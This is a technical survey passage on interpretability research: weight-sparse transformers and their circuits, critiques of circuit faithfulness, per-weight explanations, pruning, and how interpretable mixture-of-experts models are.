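The locality penalties made most weights small, but many small weights can still have a large combined effect. Another way to simplify the connections is to fix the number of nonzero weights in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For a few simple tasks, they found circuits small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

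### A fixed budget of connections

The models resemble GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the $sn$ weights furthest from zero in each matrix, where $n$ is the number of entries and $s$ is the allowed fraction, and sets the rest to zero. Weights at zero still receive updates, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. Each model starts out dense, and $s$ decreases over the first half of training.

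The limit also applies to the biases and to the vectors that represent tokens. A milder limit, applied at most points in the network, allows only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. The number of nonzero weights doesn't depend on the model's width, so the researchers could add neurons without adding connections, which leaves each neuron with fewer connections on average.

Keeping most weights at zero also makes the residual stream's axes meaningful. The rotation that leaves an ordinary transformer's output unchanged would make many of the zero weights nonzero. For example, a neuron with incoming weights $(1, 0)$ has weights $(0.71, 0.71)$ after a rotation of 45 degrees. A rotated sparse model would usually exceed its budget of nonzero weights, which encourages features to line up with single coordinates during training.

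Zero weights could also remove useless links between features. Features in a dense model share a narrow stream, so the weights can link features that have no useful effect on each other, including some that never occur together in the data. Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, calls these links interference weights. According to the short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage of weight sparsity is that it rules out such links, though at "a terrible cost" in training. This guarantee depends on treating each neuron and each coordinate of the stream as a feature, so it is weaker if features are still spread over several neurons or coordinates.

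### Circuits with a sixteenth of the edges

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for a small circuit that could still do it. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and coordinates of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes them. The edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. The search gives every node a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and minimizes

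$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i,$$

where $c$ sets the price of keeping a node. A removed node still outputs a constant, its average activation over the training data. This is called mean ablation. The researchers looked for circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes made the sparse model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

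The 16-fold difference probably overstates how much simpler the computation became, because sparse weights can reduce the number of edges even if a circuit uses just as many nodes. If 50 nodes write and 50 read, a dense matrix connects them with 2,500 edges, while a matrix with one weight in a hundred nonzero would have about 25 edges between the same number of randomly chosen nodes. The dense model is also at a disadvantage because the axes of its stream are arbitrary. A feature that occupies one direction may need hundreds of coordinates, and rotating the stream to line up with the features would lower the count.

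Making a model of fixed size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. The researchers had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Two circuits traced by hand

The clearest circuit closes strings. Its main step uses an attention head, which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Where the two match well, the head copies another quantity, the value, from the earlier token to the current position.

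Two neurons in the first feedforward layer activate at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later attention layer, a head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query is a positive constant at the token where the string should end, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a closing double mark, and a negative result a single one.

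This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components (the two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel) have 41 edges in all, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. One of its nodes is also easy to interpret on ordinary code. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although the researchers picked it because it was unusually clean.

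A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

Averaging is an imperfect way to count because the result depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, the same as a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens. If the model uses this circuit, it should fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list twice.

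The researchers confirmed both predictions, and both the complete model and the extracted circuit failed on long lists. Dense models of similar ability did too. These successful predictions are better evidence than the circuit's accuracy on its own task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it.

### What the drawings leave out

The drawing of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The drawing also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples chosen for the task. Their account of how the model tracks a variable's type is only partial and involves seven channels with 100 edges in total.

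To simplify the bracket circuit, the researchers removed an attention layer that seemed to repeat an earlier layer's signal, and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the later signal was really a copy. Removing the later signal from the full model raised the loss by 0.004 nats, while replacing it with a scaled version of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The scaled earlier signal therefore accounts for over four-fifths of the later signal's effect on the loss, but not all of it.

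In more complex circuits, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though less so than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes might be inherently useful. Much wider models might remove it; theirs had thousands of coordinates per layer, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of entries.

The strength of an activation can also carry information. In the bracket circuit, one node has different levels for code outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list, so we can't infer the depth just from knowing that the node is active. To see how common this was, the researchers restricted each node in a circuit to two values and measured how much worse the circuit became. Many circuits still worked, but among models with the same total number of weights, the restriction generally hurt those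 with fewer nonzero weights more.

As the network loses connections, its circuits have fewer edges but seem to depend more on exact activation strengths. This is one of the study's more direct signs of relocation, though the results were noisy and many of the strengths may still have simple meanings, such as depth.

The researchers deliberately kept some complexity in the model by adding a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Without it, the sparse weights would have to store which tokens tend to follow which. Each entry is easy to read on its own, so moving complexity into the table may be a good tradeoff, but a count of circuit edges doesn't include that complexity.

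The largest known drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Chips multiply dense blocks of numbers efficiently, and scattered zeros break up these blocks. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. The extra computation is needed whether or not the simpler circuits also move some complexity elsewhere.

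### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories and tested whether the circuits were faithful. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark.

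The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks can't be just the result of fewer weights between the same number of nodes.

The first test of faithfulness was a nonsense task. The correct next word after a prompt such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

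The search can produce such a result because choosing which nodes to keep is itself a kind of training. If a model has 20,000 nodes, there are about $2^{320}$ ways to choose 30 of them, and the nonsense rule only involves sorting ten names into two groups and attaching a word to each group. A good score on such a small task is therefore weak evidence that the full model contains the same mechanism. Earlier experiments on images had found that selecting parts of a network with random weights could give good performance. The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but without that comparison, 30 nodes might have seemed impressively small.

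Circuits for the real tasks had problems too. In the full model, an attention head used for the "he" or "she" task attended mainly to the name. The extracted circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head gave every earlier token equal weight. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. It was simple and accurate on the task, but it omitted the step the full model used to find the name.

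Some nodes also changed roles. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names and near zero on other words. In the full model, the same node was positive on male names instead. Another node in the extracted circuit detected the gender of the first name and lowered the score of "him" if the name was female. In the full model, its activation at the last word did not depend on the first name. A third node identified questions only after the search had removed the rest of the network.

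These changes can occur because a node's input depends on the other nodes. If we replace many of them with constants, the remaining nodes receive inputs they would not receive in the full model. Researchers who label a node from its activations inside the circuit are then describing the altered network. A simple way to check for this is to compare the node's activations before and after pruning.

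Drori also tested inputs slightly different from those used in the search. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun matches the gender of the first name. The search used only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

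On such sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that performed well on the original sentences. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they used the wrong rule. Circuits from the same model could therefore perform equally well on the original sentences but make opposite predictions on others.

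### LayerNorm and constant values

Rescaling explains part of the problem. Removing nodes usually makes the activations smaller overall, so LayerNorm scales up those that remain. In the full model, for example, ten nodes might each add 1 in the direction that favours the correct word, while everything else in the stream has length 24. Dividing by the total length gives a signal of $10/26$, or about 0.38. If we keep only two of the ten nodes and the rest of the stream shrinks to length 1, the signal becomes $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, which is more than twice its value in the full model.

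Drori prevented this by making the circuit divide by the same numbers as the full model. In the example, the two remaining nodes would then produce a signal of only $2/26$, or 0.08. Circuits with this restriction needed many more nodes to perform equally well. They handled same-gender sentences better in a model with 3,072 coordinates but worse in one with 1,024, so the restriction removes one shortcut without making the circuits reliably faithful.

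Drori replaced removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI's experiments used the nodes' average activations. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter who had worked on the OpenAI experiments was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, since the circuits in those experiments had generally been smaller with averages. The commenter also found the evidence of nodes changing roles very clear, and wondered what would happen in models trained without LayerNorm.

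The results therefore do not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, and the confirmed predictions about brackets are good evidence for at least one of them. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is not a full test either. If a node is irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it normally takes should not harm performance. In their early experiments, circuits that passed this stricter test were much harder to find.

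Another reply, from someone working on a different way to decompose networks, explained how removing nodes can create a behaviour. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score of "is" after a male name and another subtracts 5, so they cancel in the full model. If the search removes the second node, the first appears to be a mechanism for predicting "is" after male names.

The commenter suggested an adversarial test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an opposing algorithm then restores the removed nodes that do the most damage. In the example, it would restore the node that subtracts 5, and the false circuit would fail. The algorithm has to restore the same nodes for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses adversarial ablation in a related method, applied to a model with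 about 67 million parameters.

A third commenter objected that searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that this doesn't prove we can learn nothing about a screw's purpose from its shape. This is a fair defence of studying networks in general, but the concern is whether this search can distinguish a mechanism the model uses from one the search assembled.

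Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about weight-sparse training itself. A fairer test would be to choose a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning algorithm to find circuits that satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Until then, the 16-fold figure compares how few edges are enough to perform a task, and explaining how the model performs it may take more edges.

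### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from an otherwise complete model and looked for where the model's predictions changed, rather than searching for circuits. Removing one weight disturbs the network much less than replacing most of its nodes.

They sampled weights from the feedforward layers. For each one, a language model examined the affected passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions that tried to identify where the weight mattered. The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where a function applied. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight active only where function $f$ applies, the function's recovery is

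$$R(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

A recovery of 1 means those places account for all of the weight's benefit. But a function that applied everywhere would also score 1, so the researchers also calculated the recovery for all the other places, $R(\neg f)$. The final score is the smaller of $R(f)$ and $1 - R(\neg f)$. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half the text. A function that picked places at random would have an expected score of at most 0.5.

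The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because it requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
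| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Stricter testing widened the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The ranking of the models stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the functions, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points, so the comparison is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Some of the gap may come from the size of each weight's effect. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test, but the dense models had very few high-impact weights. A dense model can spread one simple function over many weights, each with an effect too small to measure reliably. As with the count of circuit edges, the dense model's arbitrary axes would make its weights harder to explain even if the underlying features were just as simple.

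The test can reveal distinctions among a neuron's connections that even a clear label for the neuron would miss. One neuron in the OpenAI model seemed to detect numbers, and several of its nine incoming weights mattered for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responded to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its weights raised its activity for these verbs, and others lowered it for verbs of thought such as "believed".

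The functions describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. They also mostly depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, so the percentages may be too low. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 with a function limited to the current token, and 0.83 with one that included the previous eight. A weight involved in planning could easily fail for the same reason, since its importance might depend on a long stretch of text.

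Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if we count the zeros. But we could bring this percentage as close to 100% as we like by adding neurons with no connections. The nonzero weights do all the computation, and about 85–90% of them did not pass the strictest test.

### Removing weights after training

Training a sparse model takes a lot of compute, so it would be convenient if developers could get the same benefit by deleting weights from a finished model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on vision transformers that classify photographs. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the models further to recover some of their accuracy. A control model kept all its weights and received the same further training.

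The remaining weights formed clearer groups, with stronger connections within groups and weaker ones between them. The main model's modularity score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of its weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed. Its circuits also contained about three times fewer weights at 70% and nine times fewer at 90%. This evidence alone would suggest that the computation had become much simpler.

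But the pruned models' circuits did not have fewer nodes. Zhang looked for the nodes needed to decide whether an image belonged to a class, such as American alligators, and compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. The circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned models' circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

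Zhang's search addressed two of Drori's concerns. It looked for circuits that matched the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so it did not reward circuits for correcting the model's mistakes. It also limited how much LayerNorm could amplify the remaining nodes. Without this limit, the circuits of the dense and 70%-pruned models became much less faithful than those of the 90%-pruned models, which could have made heavy pruning look like simplification.

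The circuits were large, but they identified what each class depended on. Zhang tested this by pruning the dense model without further training and then restoring some of the deleted weights. Pruning cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the drop in log-probability, compared with at most 42% for an equal number of weights elsewhere.

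The pruned models were also fragile, which might have made their circuits look larger than they were. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their averages, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models kept about half, and the 90%-pruned models kept almost none. When Zhang instead replaced nodes with activations from other images, one 70%-pruned model still had larger circuits than the dense model, but there was no clear difference for a 90%-pruned one.

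Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity limit can reorganize a computation, while pruning only removes weights from one that has already formed. The study doesn't test this explanation because it did not train sparse vision transformers from scratch. It also used a different architecture and different tasks from OpenAI's. But it shows why having fewer edges is not enough to establish that a network has become simpler.

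It may be possible to obtain sparse connections with less compute and without deleting parts of the original computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix as the product of two mostly zero matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. In models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units had fewer edges than circuits from other methods that reproduced the original model equally well. Unlike pruning, this method creates new units, so a dense network may have a sparser description than its original neurons and coordinates suggest.

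### Bridges and the test of relocation

Weight sparsity is a stricter test than SoLU of whether features move elsewhere, because it limits every layer, so features can't simply move to an unconstrained attention head or feedforward layer. But they can still spread over several nodes or depend on activation strengths, and the table of token pairs has no limit. Some evidence suggests that features do move into activation strengths, and there is clear evidence that weight sparsity requires more computation.

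The experiments can't show that training with mostly zero weights removes complexity. The sparse and dense models performed equally well, but they differed greatly in width and in the computation required. Finding small circuits for 20 simple tasks also doesn't measure how much complexity the whole network contains. Gao's post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. A fuller comparison would have to include both the nonzero values and the choice of which connections to keep, which a later section counts in bits.

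Gao and colleagues also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, which could eventually help with such a comparison. They trained bridges between the two models before every attention and feedforward layer. Each bridge has one map that predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's and another that does the reverse. They also trained the sparse model to keep the dense model's predictions unchanged when a bridge carries activations from one model to the other partway through a run.

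In a test with four-layer models, the researchers changed a sparse coordinate that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They made a similar change to a coordinate that indicated whether a line of code should end in a colon, but it had a weaker effect. This shows that some sparse features correspond to directions that affect the dense model's output, but it doesn't show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

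The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or goal-seeking. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale to circuits for high-level goals, which would presumably need far more than two neurons and two attention channels. A bridge would also have to be accurate on the inputs where those goals mattered. Researchers reading the sparse circuit would miss any part of the dense model's computation that the sparse model failed to reproduce.

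## Routing computation through many small experts

The scattered zeros in weight-sparse models make them inefficient to train and run. A mixture-of-experts model instead skips whole blocks of weights. Developers adopted this design to save computation, not to make networks readable, and it is now standard. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the website Artificial Analysis all used it. If the design also made networks easier to interpret, that benefit would require almost no extra computation.

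A mixture-of-experts layer takes the place of a feedforward layer. It contains $N$ smaller feedforward networks, the experts, and a router, which is usually a single matrix. The router multiplies the token's vector $h$ by this matrix to give each expert a score. Only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

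The weights $g_i$ also come from the scores. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture of experts is the same as one very wide feedforward layer with most of its neurons switched off. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons, and if two experts run, at most 4,096 neurons can be active. A mixture of experts is therefore a form of activation sparsity in which neurons are switched off in blocks, with each expert forming one block.

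In theory, routing computation through many small experts should reduce superposition. In a dense layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses computation on every token, even though it is almost always inactive. If the layer runs only the parts it needs, a reserved neuron uses very little computation. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) consider the extreme case of one expert for every set of features that could occur together. If there are 100 features and at most five are ever present at once, each expert needs only five dimensions and no superposition. But this would take about 75 million experts, and the router would have to recognize which features were present.

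### Superposition in a toy mixture

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea by adding a router to the compress-and-reconstruct toy model. Each expert $e$ has its own matrix $W^e$, which compresses the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, and the network combines the reconstructions of the $k$ experts that run. To measure superposition, they calculated the number of features per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

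The term $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of an expert's feature vectors, so it approximates the number of features the expert represents. The factor $p_e$ reflects how much the network uses the expert. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

They use "monosemantic" for features with little superposition, not for neurons that respond to only one feature. By this definition, the French and chess features would be monosemantic because their arrows are at right angles, even though each neuron responds to both.

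With 100 equally important features, a dense network with 20 dimensions represented more features than it had dimensions. Three mixture-of-experts networks, also with 20 dimensions in total, stayed closer to one feature per dimension. They had 4 experts with 1 active, 10 with 2 active, and 20 with 5 active, and the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose.

The formula may account for part of the trend across the three mixtures. The paper describes $p_e$ both as the probability that an expert is used and as its average weight after routing. The probabilities add up to $k$, but the weights add up to 1. If the researchers used the weights, dividing by $k$ would make the result for the third mixture five times too low. The first mixture has $k = 1$ and avoids this problem, so its contrast with the dense network is more reliable.

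The dense network also had a lower loss than the mixtures at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The mixtures therefore seem to give up some performance for interpretability, at least when the networks have the same total size. But they also did less computation, since they used only four or five dimensions for any one input.

The share of active experts was nearly constant in this experiment, at 20–25%. Chaudhari and colleagues varied it in a second set of tests, with two or three features and one active expert out of a total of one, two or three. The dense networks changed abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. In the mixtures, these changes were mostly gradual, and some experts had much less superposition. But each extra expert also added dimensions, so the networks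 with a smaller active share were also larger. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the share.

In a third experiment, the mixtures fell far short of one clean feature, meaning one free of superposition, per dimension. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 had no clean features, and the average was about 0.7 clean features per expert. When the researchers initialized the router so that each expert received its own set of features, the average rose to about 1.0. With this initialization, an input containing only an expert's clean feature always went to that expert.

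The toy router also has the advantage of reading the original list of features before any compression. In a transformer, the router reads the residual stream, where features may already be in superposition.

### Monet and its 262,144 experts

If more experts help, it makes sense to use a very large number of them. In image classifiers, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that each expert affected fewer classes as the number of experts grew. But large numbers of experts are hard to store. Even in PEER, an earlier design in which each expert is a single neuron, a million experts would take about 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream.

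Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, avoided this by building experts from interchangeable halves. Each layer stores 512 first halves $U_i$ and 512 second halves $V_j$, and any first half can combine with any second half, which gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts. Leaving out the offsets, a single routing head computes

$$\sum_{i,j} g_i\,g'_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i h) = \Big(\sum_j g'_j V_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(U_i h)\Big).$$

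The right-hand side takes little compute, but it also shows that the experts are not independent. If a head selects experts (1, 1) and (2, 2), it must also select (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each expert also shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511. Using several heads loosens the first restriction but not the second. Park and colleagues also built a vertical version, which joins left and right halves instead.

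The Monet models were slightly less accurate than the dense models. The table gives their average scores on eight benchmarks, without examples in the prompt. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, but the Monet models are slightly larger.

| Dense model size | Dense | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 billion | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
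| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The evidence that experts are interpretable comes from examples of what they respond to and from the effects of removing them. One expert responded to U.S. states, another to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a third to "Bay" in "Bayesian". In a model trained on code, removing the experts associated with Python lowered its Python score by 30.6 percentage points and its scores in five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. In a general model, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, and average benchmark performance did not change.

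These interventions show that knowledge of a broad topic is concentrated in a removable group of experts. They don't show that each expert in the group holds only one concept, since an expert that mixed ten unrelated facts about Python would pass the same test. Park and colleagues leave quantitative scoring of individual experts as an open question.

### MoE-X and scoring on chess

Yang and colleagues did score individual units, and Monet performed poorly. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of chess games, where the board position provides 768 known features, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "a white knight is on f3". Coverage takes the score of the neuron that best detects each feature and averages these scores. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons that detect features with at least 95% precision can together recover the whole board.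 Both metrics use F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

Their own design, MoE-X, has only eight experts per layer, with two active. Unlike an ordinary mixture, it uses ReLU inside the experts and a router that estimates which experts will have the fewest active neurons. The models in the table use similar numbers of parameters per token. Switch is an ordinary mixture of eight experts.

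| Model | Reconstruction | Coverage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| Dense | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet and PEER did poorly because both build an expert's score from two parts, so the experts' scores depend on one another. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a status report on extending these two designs, argues that even a failed attempt would help explain why interpretable units are harder to build into a network than to extract from it afterwards.

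Other parts of the comparison favour MoE-X. Its weights started from a trained dense model. When the researchers trained it from scratch, it scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, while a dense model with extra training scored 0.377 and 0.674. MoE-X also has 16,384 neurons that could match each feature, against 4,096 in the dense model, and having more candidates improves the best match. In a preliminary study, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, though the training may have differed.

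Most of the gain in reconstruction came from ReLU. Adding it to the ordinary mixture of experts raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829, and then adding the new router raised it only to 0.840. MoE-X had about 4,091 active neurons at a time without ReLU and about 166 with it. Sparsity inside the experts therefore contributes at least as much to making the neurons readable as the division into experts does.

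On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 and 18.4 for Switch. The larger MoE-X slightly outperformed Switch. Both mixtures had more active parameters than the dense model and far more in total, so these results don't show that a model can be made readable without losing performance at equal size. In a separate test, a language model used short descriptions of the neurons to predict when they would fire. Its predictions were about as accurate as those for sparse-autoencoder features in the smaller model, and more accurate in the larger one. This test sampled activations of every strength, so it avoids the main weakness of the SoLU study.

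### Are experts in ordinary models monosemantic?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 existing language models by training simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. A mixture with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them used per token, beat a dense model with 7 billion, so size alone does not explain the result. Neurons also matched single concepts more closely in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which runs 25%, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, but these models differ in many other ways.

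The method probably exaggerates the difference. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the whole model, which for Qwen3 means the best of 6,144. They tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it. Of 5,000 sampled tokens, an average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310, leaving fewer than 80 for the final test. The researchers balanced positive and negative examples before this filtering, and if they did not rebalance them afterwards, the router rather than the expert could have done much of the detection. When 90% of an expert's tokens are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95.

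Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts from the passages where each had its largest effect, and found narrow functions such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Other studies are less favourable. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that about 15% of 8,192 tiny experts were clearly monosemantic and 65% were moderately polysemantic, based on the ten words each expert promoted most.

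An expert can also do different work for different inputs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the neurons that mattered most in each subject area. If routing alone explained the differences between areas, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance. For example, if an expert had ten important neurons for code and six for law, all six would be among the ten. The actual overlap was smaller, so a single label for an expert can hide a change in what it computes.

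### Information in the choice of experts

Even if every expert had a clear label, the choice of experts could carry information that the labels leave out. A layer that selects 8 of 128 experts can convey up to 40 bits per token, so 48 such layers can convey up to about 1,900. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only 17 bits.

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from the selected experts alone. This measures the information in the router's output, but not whether features moved from neurons to the router's choices. To establish that, researchers would have to show that the choices represent features that neurons represented in a comparable network. Comparing the networks' outputs can't settle this either, because two routes can give identical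 outputs, as *Router Drift Control* (2026) explains.

A router with 128 experts computes 128 weighted sums of the residual stream, so it can respond to at most 128 directions. Ye and colleagues used the router's weights to split the stream into a part that can affect the current choice of expert and a part at right angles to it that cannot. In the middle layers of six models, language, token identity and position were mostly in the part that cannot affect the choice. The other part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy but the next layer's with only about 35%.

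Because successive routers respond to different properties, a sequence of expert choices can be more specific than any one choice. With two experts in each of three layers, there are six experts but eight possible paths. Each expert handles tokens from four paths, so it can look polysemantic even if every path has one meaning.

Ye and colleagues found such a pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers often shared a meaning across languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. But with 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion such paths, and dividing text that finely could make almost any groups look coherent. When the researchers clustered the readable and unread parts of the stream separately, at least 95% of the clusters from each part were interpretable, although ten tokens from a readable cluster included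 an average of 4.3 distinct tokens, compared with 1.1 for an unread cluster.

This is the best evidence that some features are in combinations of experts rather than in single experts. But the study did not measure relocation, because it did not compare the models with dense ones or with mixtures of fewer experts.

Experts that run together in one layer can overlap too. In the toy mixture with one active expert, features assigned to different experts cannot interfere. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found that the experts it studied did not occupy separate sets of directions, but they were not interchangeable either. Replacing the chosen experts with an equally busy set increased the unexplained part of the token's vector in all 18 cases, by a median of 28%. Superposition across experts is therefore possible, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge, but this result does not show how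 many features are involved.

### Attention and the shared stream

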